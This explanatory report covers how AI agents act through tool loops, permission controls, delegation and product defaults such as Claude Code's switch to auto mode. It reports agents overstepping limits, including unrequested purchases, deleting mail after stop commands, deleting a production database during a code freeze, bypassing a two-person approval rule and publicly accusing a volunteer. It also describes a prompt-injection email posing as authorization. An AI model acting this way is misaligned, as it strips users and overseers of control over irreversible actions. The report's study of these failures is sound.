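# Default behaviours and user controls for AI agents: delegation, consent and trust

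## How an AI agent acts, and where a user can control it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing its own steps. A chatbot leaves the person to act on its answer, whereas an agent sends the email, changes the file or pays for the taxi itself. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and run software. Both companies also sell agents that work with a person's mail, calendar and browser. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, then repeats until it has finished or needs a person.

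People who hand a task to an AI agent give up some of the choices in it. The product's internal workings determine how many choices they give up and whether they can take them back partway through.

### The loop

Suppose a user with a flight on Friday messages an assistant, "Clear my inbox, tidy my calendar and book me a ride to the airport." The assistant has access to the user's mail, calendar and ride-service account, which has a saved card.

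The model cannot open a mailbox. It takes in text and produces text, and everything else falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and an inbox assistant can follow the same steps:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the company's own instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the environment and the user's sentence.
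2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one concrete operation. Here the first tool call might ask for a list of unread mail.
3. The harness executes the call and appends the result, in this case the list, to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces the next tool call, perhaps to archive forty newsletters. The harness executes that one too, and so on.
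5. When the model produces a message and no tool call, the turn ends and control returns to the user. The message may report that the work is done, or it may be a question.

The model finds a notice from the airline in the user's mail saying that the flight now leaves at 9:20 instead of 11:40. It sees a call with a colleague at nine on the calendar and requests a new time for it, which sends the colleague a notification. Then it searches for cars and requests one for 6:45, which charges the card. The user hadn't mentioned the colleague or said what time the car should come.

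A single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. The harness replaces the history with a summary when the prompt nears that limit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. So a user who began with "keep everything from my landlord" cannot be certain that those words are still in the context window three hundred emails later.

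### Where a person can step in

There are five points in such a run at which the user can exercise control.

| Control point | What the user might do in the example |
|---|---|
| Settings before the run | Let the assistant read mail and calendar freely, require a question before any invitation goes out, block permanent deletion |
| Approval of a plan | Read the list of intended steps and strike out the one that moves the call |
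| Approval of an action | See the car, the pick-up time and the fare, then allow or deny the booking |
| Interruption | Notice that receipts are going into the archive and stop the run |
| Review and undo | Go through the changes, restore the receipts, cancel the car |

Settings save users the most effort because one choice can cover many actions. In Anthropic's apps, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Coding agents group these choices into permission modes, which set what kinds of action the agent can take without asking. Some products give users much less control. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to give approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where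 the model operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for that browser.

Plan approval lets the user decide on a strategy rather than on each step. Anthropic introduced it in Claude Code because tasks with dozens of actions produced dozens of prompts, which users sometimes stopped paying attention to. The model explores and writes a plan, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits until the user approves it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's approval also determines how later actions are reviewed. One "yes" option hands the review to a second model, and another keeps the user approving each edit. A plan covers only what the model foresaw. If the airline's notice turns up in the fortieth message, a plan written before the model opened the mail won't mention the nine o'clock call.

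Users approve actions at step 3 of the loop, where the harness holds back the tool call until the user answers a confirmation prompt. To the user, this looks much like a question from the model, but the prompt appears because a rule matched, whereas the model's question appears because the model generated it instead of a tool call. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions by placing it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, whereas users interrupt only slightly more often. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the training works, but the data include no model without that training, only a comparison of complex and simple tasks, so they don't establish what caused the difference.

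Interrupting an agent does not reverse tool calls that have already gone through. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress, and a correction typed without stopping reaches the model once the current calls have finished. The user who stops the inbox run on seeing the receipts will still find many of them in the archive, and the colleague may already have read the notice.

Finally, undo works best for edits to local files, but nearly everything in the airport trip example happens on remote systems. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic states explicitly that no such snapshot exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployed services. For the airport trip, what the user can undo depends on the mail provider and the ride company, and the notice to the colleague probably can't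 be taken back.

### What holds an agent back

If a user wants the assistant never to delete an email, there are three ways to prevent deletion, and they fail in different ways.

A user can write a limit on what the agent may do in the request itself. Whether the limit works depends on the model's trained tendency to follow instructions and to stop when in doubt. This is the most flexible kind of restraint, because a model can apply a phrase like "nothing important" to a message that no rule describes. However, the model may not always follow the limit, and nothing outside the model checks whether it does.

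According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness enforces permission rules itself rather than leaving them to the model. Instructions in a prompt change what the model tries to do, but not what the harness permits. If a user denies an entire tool, the harness removes it from the model's view. A narrower rule, such as one against the command that deletes files, leaves the tool in place and blocks only the requests that match. A short script that deletes the same files but has a different name may not match the rule, so the harness may not block it.

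The third restraint lies outside both the model and the harness, in the limits of the accounts and the environment. If the user connected the mailbox with permission to read and label but not to delete, the mail service refuses the deletion, whoever requests it. On a computer, a sandbox provides similar protection. It is a closed-off environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can access. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code confines the agent to chosen folders and approved servers. In Codex, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must ask before crossing it. The agent can work inside the boundary without asking.

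A sandbox protects only part of an assistant's work. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other providers have to enforce their own guardrails. An email sent through a mail connector, for example, does not pass through the sandbox on the laptop. For the inbox assistant, the permissions on the connected accounts therefore matter most. These permissions are coarse, because an assistant that is allowed to send invitations can also send the wrong one.

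Prompt injection shows why it is useful to know which of these restraints is at work. In a prompt injection, the agent mistakes text in a page, file or message for instructions from its user. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. This is possible because step 3 of the loop puts the content of every email into the same prompt as the user's request, and current language models enforce no security boundary between the two. David C explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

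Training helps against crude attacks. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up on staff restructuring and stated that the assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI concludes that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. In the inbox example, they could require confirmation before any message goes to a new address, or use a mail connection that cannot send, and both safeguards work even when the model follows the malicious instructions.

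### The debate before language models

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated at two conferences how much users should delegate to software agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and their actions are rapid, incremental and reversible, with immediate feedback. He argued that people who can predict what a system will do stay in control and will take responsibility for the result, whereas talk of intelligent agents blurs who is responsible. Maes replied that computing had become too large and changeable for anyone to steer by hand, and that overloaded people delegate, as they do with a car mechanic. Yet Maes called the two approaches complementary and insisted that users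 "must never feel out of control". Maes also conceded that it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing, and so had chosen tasks in which errors, such as suggesting a dull web page, do little harm.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting). Designers could set the level of automation for each function separately, instead of choosing between manual and automatic for the whole system. An inbox assistant could gather and sort mail with no human involvement, propose which meeting to move and let the user send the message. A single rank for the whole system, as in an earlier ten-step scale or recent schemes with five levels of agent autonomy, hides these differences. The per-action settings in today's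 products follow much the same idea as the 2000 model.

Designers can no longer assume that they know what the system might do. Kasbah, one of the agents that Maes described, could only haggle over second-hand goods on terms set by its owner. The owner told it to ask $12 for a particular CD, to go no lower than $9, and to hold the price until a two-month period was nearly up. Language-model agents, by contrast, have what Michael and Roesner call "an arbitrary range of actions". Claude Code can run any command that its user could type. Nobody can review every possible action in advance and tick the ones to allow, and the same program that sorts newsletters can now make the serious errors that Maes avoided.

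The instructions have changed as well. Anthropic advises people to brief Claude Code as they would a capable colleague, with context and direction, and to let it work out which files to read and which commands to run. Leaving those details to the agent is much of the appeal, but it also means that the user's one sentence about the inbox, the calendar and the ride doesn't specify whether "clear" means archive or delete, whether the assistant may answer mail, or what the car may cost. The model has to fill each gap itself or ask. It can fill some by looking, since the airport and the new departure time are in the airline's email. But it can't learn from any file it can open whether the colleague will mind losing the nine o'clock call.

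## Delegation: what a user hands over and what the agent may infer

Delegation is the transfer of authority to carry out a task, together with discretion over how to do it. A user who asks an assistant to tidy a calendar gives it the authority to change the calendar and leaves it most of the decisions about what to change. Dragging a file into a folder involves no delegation, because the user makes every choice.

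Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, apply the terms of agency law to AI agents. In agency law, a principal agrees that an agent may act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent's most basic duty is to stay within the authority it has received. The paper opens with the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent produces the list, but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotions. Emily loses nothing she wanted, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure because she had asked only for suggestions and kept the decision for herself. They argue that overreach damages the user's control and trust even when the outcome is fine, and that at work the user may have to answer for whatever the agent did.

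### Able, authorized, preferred, useful

It is easy to confuse what an agent can do, what the user authorized, what the user would prefer and what would be useful, because they often coincide. Suppose the assistant from the airport trip can also make phone calls. It reads the airline's notice and then, without being asked, calls the airport to confirm that the flight leaves at 9:20. The table compares that call with other things the assistant might do.

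| Action | Able? | Authorized? | Preferred? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the airline's email for the departure time | Yes | Yes, the ride depends on it | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Book the car for 6:45 | Yes | Yes | Unknown, some people like to leave later | Yes |
| Permanently delete old newsletters, as the user asked | No, if the mail connection cannot delete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a gym membership that the user seems not to use | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
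| Call the airport to confirm the flight | Yes | No | Depends on the person | Slightly |

The call might help, because a wrong departure time would mean the car was booked for the wrong time too. But the agent can only guess whether the user would want it to call. Some users would be pleased, while others would mind that a synthetic voice had given their name and booking number to a stranger. Even if the user approved afterwards, the agent would have made the call without that approval.

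Authorization doesn't have to be explicit. The user never mentioned the airline's email, but nobody can book a sensible ride to the airport without knowing when the flight leaves, so the request covers reading it. The request doesn't cover the call, because the email already gives the time. If the email and the booking page gave different times and no website settled the matter, the agent would have to find out another way, and an anonymous question to the information desk would come much closer to what the user asked for. Changing the user's seat during that call would still go too far. A user who writes "make sure I don't miss my flight" has delegated an outcome, which leaves the agent more room for checking than a request to book a car.

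One of Zhang and colleagues' cases depends on a similarly small difference, between reading a forum and posting on it. A user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code through the user's account. The permission to consult the forum covered reading but not posting, because other people see a post under the user's name.

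### Five levels of autonomy

An agent's discretion also depends on how often the product involves the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Controls the user needs |
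|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and works, and the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow, and approval before any suggestion runs |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Editing the plan, dividing the tasks, taking over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Commenting, requesting changes and pausing, possibly with no direct takeover |
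| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Choosing in advance which actions need approval, supplying passwords, approving or rejecting |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues vary an agent's level of autonomy on a single request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, while keeping the model, tools and computer the same. At level 1, the user searches the web and the agent suggests queries. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan and asks the user which parts of the literature to examine more closely. At level 5, it returns a finished report with its own data analysis. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one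 run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

Under this argument, a company can't defend an agent's independence by pointing to how good the model has become. But independence and capability are harder to separate in measurement. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent with no user involvement, then adding involvement round by round until the agent passes a threshold. They would assign its level based on the least involvement it needed. The test would give the same level to an agent that needs a person because its developers made it stop and ask as to one that needs a person because it can't do the task.

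An agent's autonomy level also doesn't specify what the user authorized. An inbox assistant at level 4 that asks before every payment might still call the airport without asking, because nobody listed phone calls among the actions that need approval.

### Overreach without an attacker

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's dealings with agents go wrong. The researchers started with 3,754 records from two public incident repositories, screened 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept 695. Two of them derived twelve kinds of failure from these incidents, revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They also noted whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy). They coded 139 incidents independently to check their agreement. Cohen's kappa for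 the kinds of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The largest category was boundary violation, in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. It covered 261 of the 695 incidents, or 38%, though an incident could fall under more than one category. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another, a software project turned down a contribution from a coding agent, and the agent looked up the volunteer who had rejected it and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

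Boundary violations made up almost the same share of low-autonomy incidents (170 of 453) as of high-autonomy ones (91 of 242). These figures don't establish whether keeping the user involved helps. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences because the repositories contain only reported incidents. They also define agents broadly. One low-autonomy case involves an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The 91 high-autonomy cases are the ones that resemble today's assistants and coding agents.

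Incident records cannot show how often agents overreach, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure that rate under controlled conditions. They turned 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks in ten areas, from travel to healthcare. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it and which actions were unauthorized. The unauthorized actions were technically possible in the test environment, but the agent could always complete the task without them. The researchers ran four models on every task, each at two reasoning-effort settings and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one configuration of Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

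Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks in which the pressure to overreach came from either a malicious injection or ordinary circumstances. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs without one, so attackers don't explain the overreach. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), and agents overreached about as often in runs that completed the task as in those that didn't.

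Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. This is only a correlation. A language model also played the user and refused every proposal outside the authorization, which a person in a hurry might not do.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, but their data don't support that rate for everyday use. Every task was based on a known failure and included a pressure to repeat it, so the figure measures how often agents overreach under that kind of pressure. However, the judges looked only for actions specified in advance, so they would have missed any other overreach.

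*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their authorised limits when no attacker is involved. Each of the 648 tasks in its Authorization Drift Benchmark can be completed by a laborious method within the limits, but also offers an attractive shortcut outside them. In one task, the user wants a follow-up email, and the contact record in the prompt contains enough to write it. Some agents also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. The study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. The six models that completed at least 90% of their tasks crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by reading data they didn't need. The limits rarely made a task impossible, since at least one run succeeded without crossing a boundary for 86% of the tasks analysed.

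These rates are high partly because of how the benchmark was built. Cao and colleagues accepted a task only if the agent committed a violation in at least two of eight trial runs, and a person who audited 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The boundaries are also open to dispute because they rest partly on "implicit professional norms" that a language model wrote into each task. A sales manager might well expect an assistant to look at a customer's history before drafting an email to them, but the benchmark counts this as a violation.

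### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions through WhatsApp. It had handled a small "toy" inbox well for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the instruction and Yue's explanation of what followed.

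The real inbox was far larger. Its contents filled the context window, so the harness condensed the history, and according to Yue, her instruction was lost in that step. In *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore describes what happened next. The agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. "Do not do that," Yue wrote, and then told it to stop and do nothing. The agent produced another message about looping until all the old mail was gone. Yue sent "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

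Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In a message afterwards, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

The cause is also uncertain. Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is only weak evidence against the account that the instruction was lost, because Yue's question had just put it back into the context. A model generates its answer from the text in its context and has no separate record of what the context contained during the deletions.

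The failed stop commands may have a simpler explanation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports readers' claim that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they are right, Yue's longer messages didn't trigger that response and reached the model as more text.

Yue called it a rookie mistake and blamed overconfidence after the weeks with the toy inbox. Those weeks were evidence that the agent could sort mail and wait for approval. But the toy inbox was too small to make the harness condense the conversation, so they gave no evidence about what would happen to the instruction when it did.

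### Instructions and enforced limits

Nothing outside the model enforced Yue's instruction, "Don't action until I tell you to". If her harness had blocked every deletion until she approved it, or if the mail connection had not had permission to delete, losing that sentence from a summary would not have mattered.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such sentences disappear. Five models received legitimate jobs in simulated workplaces, such as sorting a mailbox, refunding customers or recovering a faulty production system. Each job came with limits, for example preparing a change but waiting for its owner's approval before carrying it out. The experiments varied whether the limits stayed in the context and whether the environment made a forbidden action available. In all conditions the agent could finish or stop safely without crossing a limit.

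| Limits in the agent's context | Forbidden action available? | Runs that crossed a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Present (six settings) | No | 0% |
| Missing (six settings) | No | 0% |
| Present (six settings) | Yes | 9.33% |
| Missing (six settings) | Yes | 55% |
| Missing (ten other settings) | Yes | 62% |
| Restored (the same ten settings) | Yes | 0% |

Restoring the limits, with everything else unchanged, cut crossings from 62% to 0%. In four of the ten settings, Ying and colleagues also tested summaries of the conversation. Agents crossed a limit in 87% of runs when the summary left the limits out, and in none when it kept them. The danger therefore comes from losing the limits rather than from summarising itself, and a harness that copies the user's limits word for word into each summary would prevent many of these crossings. The experiment fits Yue's explanation but can't confirm it, because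 the researchers removed the limits on purpose. Their results don't show how often summaries in real products lose them.

Some of the zeros in the table were guaranteed because the forbidden action was unavailable. Restoring the limits to the context only gave the agents instructions, which they could have broken but did not in 250 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which matters to somebody who deletes or pays for things thousands of times a year. In the six settings of the earlier test, agents with the limits in full view crossed them in nearly one run in ten.

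Wang and colleagues use incidents to argue that an agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as a request to weigh against other requests. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a code freeze, but it deleted his production database. An enforced limit can also fail if it is tied to the wrong person's access. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its agent Kiro inherited the elevated access of the engineer who had assigned it a bug, bypassed the approval requirement and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

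### How much an agent should infer

An agent has to infer some of what its user wants, because a user who had to specify every detail might as well do the work. People choose agents partly for their initiative. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as a product that acts on its understanding of what its user wants, and relays accounts of developers who build websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep.

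Cao and colleagues' benchmark provides some quantitative evidence for this objection, and suggests that an agent can stay within its limits by getting very little done. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick drifted least often, in 3% of runs, but completed only 27% of tasks. When the researchers put one of the Qwen models into a more elaborate harness, which plans all the steps before executing them, its drift fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs without drift also fell, from 94% to 23%.

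Useful agents may not have to overreach. Cao and colleagues found that drift rises with capability across models that completed 27% to 93% of their tasks, but a model that seldom gets far into a task has few chances to overreach. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that completed most of their tasks and found no correlation between completion and overreach. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of tasks, yet GLM 5.3 overreached considerably more often.

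The objection is right about means. An agent has to work out which files to open, which time to choose and which of several equivalent tools to use, and it should do so without fuss. It can do this without inferring new authority, but Ying and colleagues' results show how easily an agent can confuse the two. When it had a legitimate goal, a working tool and no visible limit, the agent went ahead in 62% of runs and held back without being told in the other 38%.

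This suggests that a request covers the steps the task needs, whether or not the user listed them. If two methods would work, the agent should choose the one that reads less data and changes less, so it should draft the follow-up email from the contact record without accessing the manager's mailbox. The verb matters a lot because "find", "check" and "suggest" are requests for information. An agent that had read them that way would not have bought the eggs, deleted Emily's promotions or changed Yue's inbox. A limit the user sets holds until the user lifts it, however long the run lasts.

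If an extra step seems useful and the assistant thinks the user would want it, it has reason to offer that step. After booking the car, the assistant can mention that the flight has moved and ask whether it should call the airport. The user then has one more question to answer, and sometimes they would have agreed anyway. A user who finds such questions tiresome can widen the authorization in advance, for example by letting the assistant make any enquiry that doesn't reveal the booking number.

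Some requests stay ambiguous under any rule. For "clear my inbox", archiving is the safer reading, because the user can still delete the messages later. The nine o'clock call with the colleague has no safer reading, because leaving it in place clashes with the trip, and moving it commits the user to a new time that the colleague has not agreed to.

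## Defaults: what happens when nobody has chosen

A default is what an agent or a product does when the user has made no choice. A user who types "Clear my inbox" hasn't chosen between archiving and deleting, and may never have opened the settings page that controls whether the assistant asks first. The assistant's developer has already settled both matters, the first by training the model and the second by choosing a setting.

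### Trained behaviour and product settings

When a request is vague, whether the assistant archives or deletes depends mainly on how developers trained the model to interpret such requests. The user can override the interpretation the model favours with a few words, such as "delete them, don't archive". The harness and the permission mode it starts in determine if a confirmation prompt appears first, and the user can change that mode with a setting.

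If the company replaces the model and leaves the harness unchanged, the prompts will appear as before, but the new model may interpret "clear" differently, although nobody has changed a setting. Users can also look up a product default. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list memory, which carries information between conversations, as on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts and off for Team and Enterprise organisations. A trained default is harder to determine, because a model may archive in ninety-nine runs and delete in the hundredth.

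A product setting can also change how the model behaves. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who switches to it to avoid permission prompts may therefore also get fewer clarifying questions.

Products also need a default for when the user doesn't answer the agent's question. Claude Code's question dialogs used to continue by themselves if nobody answered, but they now wait unless the user opts into a timeout, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a different default for a dangerous deletion command in auto mode, where the harness denies the command if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes. Waiting can delay the task for hours and denying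 the command can make it fail, but continuing lets the agent act without the user's answer.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training. It generally favours good judgment over fixed rules, and reserves firm rules for certain cases, such as when errors would be serious enough that predictability matters more.

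Claude's defaults leave most destructive actions to its judgment. Claude should take special care before such actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. On long tasks, it should also look for ways to avoid waiting, for instance by making a choice that a person can reverse later. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany likewise describes the constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. Such standards can cover actions that no rule lists, but the model has to decide whether, for example, archiving four thousand emails is destructive enough to justify a question.

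Businesses that build products on Claude can change many of these defaults within bounds set by Anthropic, and users can make further changes that the business allows. But Claude's constitution doesn't specify who has to approve an amendment to it, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec*, ranks instructions more explicitly. Its late 2025 editions give each instruction a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override the rules at the top but can override many of those below, and context can override the lowest level, guidelines, without an explicit request. For agents, OpenAI wants the model to work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, limit side effects and make them reversible where it can, and tell the user about them.

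Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules. If the mail connection blocked a deletion, for example, the assistant would have to report that instead of looking for another way to delete the message. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

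These documents are evidence of what the developers intend, but Askell and Carlsmith themselves warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. A user who needs the agent to ask before every deletion should therefore rely on a product setting, so the default for that setting matters.

### Why people keep defaults

The classic study is Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), on organ donation. Some European countries counted people as donors only if they had signed up, while others counted everyone who had not objected. In the four sign-up countries, no more than 28% of people counted as donors. In the seven opt-out countries, at least 85% of people counted as donors. Germany's figure was 12% and Austria's was 99.98%.

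Countries differ in other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. In it, 42% of participants agreed to donate their organs when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Most people were willing to donate when they had to choose, so the opt-in rate understated how many were willing.

Johnson and Goldstein offer three explanations for why defaults stick. Changing a default takes effort, even if only the effort of deciding. People may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, a default can become the reference point against which people judge alternatives, and they tend to weigh what they would lose by switching more heavily than gains of the same size.

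Actual donations differed much less than consent did, because a donation also depends on families, doctors and hospitals. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Similarly, keeping an agent's users in an ask-first mode by default doesn't guarantee that they read its requests.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Here, d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.68 would put the average person in one group above about 75% of the other group.

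The effect varied a lot across studies. Most found that people favoured the default, but several found no significant effect and two found the opposite. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. These factors explained only part of the variation, so a designer can't assume that the average effect holds for a permission mode.

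A permission mode also differs from organ donation in how much effort it takes to keep the default. Somebody who stays on or off a donor register never has to think about it again. A programmer who stays in an ask-first mode has to answer every prompt, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number at dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Effort normally discourages people from leaving a default, but here it encourages them to leave, because doing so takes only a click on "don't ask again" in the prompt itself.

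### Claude Code's change of default

Before August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). When Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, it called this default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It conceded that nobody could start a large task under this default and walk away, and that some developers had responded by skipping permission checks altogether.

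Auto mode began as an option in a preview for the Team plan and became generally available on 10 July. That month Anthropic also renamed the ask-first mode from "default" to "Manual". Manual is no longer the default, but a user who types "default" in the settings file still gets Manual mode.

Anthropic announced the switch on 7 August, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it took effect on 14 August. The switch affected users differently depending on their account and any earlier choice.

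| Who | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team users who had never set a default | New sessions started in auto mode, with a notice in the product |
| Users on those plans who had saved a different default | They kept it, and might get a single question asking whether to switch |
| Team users whose administrator had pinned a default | Nothing changed |
| Enterprise accounts, API customers and users on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock | Auto mode stayed opt-in for the time being |

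Anthropic treated users as having chosen a mode only if they had saved a setting. This rule is reasonable, but it misses people who knew about the ask-first mode, liked it, and had no reason to save it because it was already on. Claude Code couldn't distinguish them from people who had never looked. Those who liked ask-first mode got a notice and had to act to keep it.

Anthropic said it kept Enterprise accounts opt-in to give administrators time to review the change. In the meantime, administrators could turn auto mode on for everyone. Cost was also an issue, because the reviewing model uses tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge). Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for these tokens on the day of the announcement and promised to do the same for the others. According to the changelog, it moved Enterprise and API customers to a reviewer without that charge on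 19 September. Auto mode became the default on the cloud platforms on 25 September and on every plan on 28 September.

On 29 September Anthropic also made some scripted runs, in which a program starts Claude Code and nobody is at the keyboard, start in auto mode. On 16 October it moved them back to Manual. Manual normally prompts the user to approve certain actions. In a scripted run nobody is there to answer, so it denies those actions unless the developer has allowed them in advance or supplied another way to approve them.

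The change reached Anthropic's other apps in October. In a note dated 22 October at the top of the August announcement, Anthropic wrote that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change applied to them. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the apps have no entry for the change up to 6 November, so a user who relied on them would not have learned of it.

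Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, whatever the plan or provider. Sessions still start in Manual for organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data. Anyone else can save Manual as their default, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

A saved choice may not apply in every project, though. Claude Code checks the launch command for a starting mode, then the settings files, and uses the built-in default if neither sets one. A project's settings file overrides the user's own. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores an auto mode setting in a project file, but then applies the built-in default instead of the user's saved mode. That default is now auto, so a user who had saved Manual would apparently still start in auto mode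 in such a project.

### Whether a cautious default is safest

There is a simple argument for starting every user in an ask-first mode:

1. Most people keep the mode that the product starts in.
2. People who keep an ask-first mode see a question before each consequential action, and refuse the dangerous ones.
3. The few who leave know what protection they are giving up.
4. So the ask-first default protects most users, and costs the others only a change of setting.

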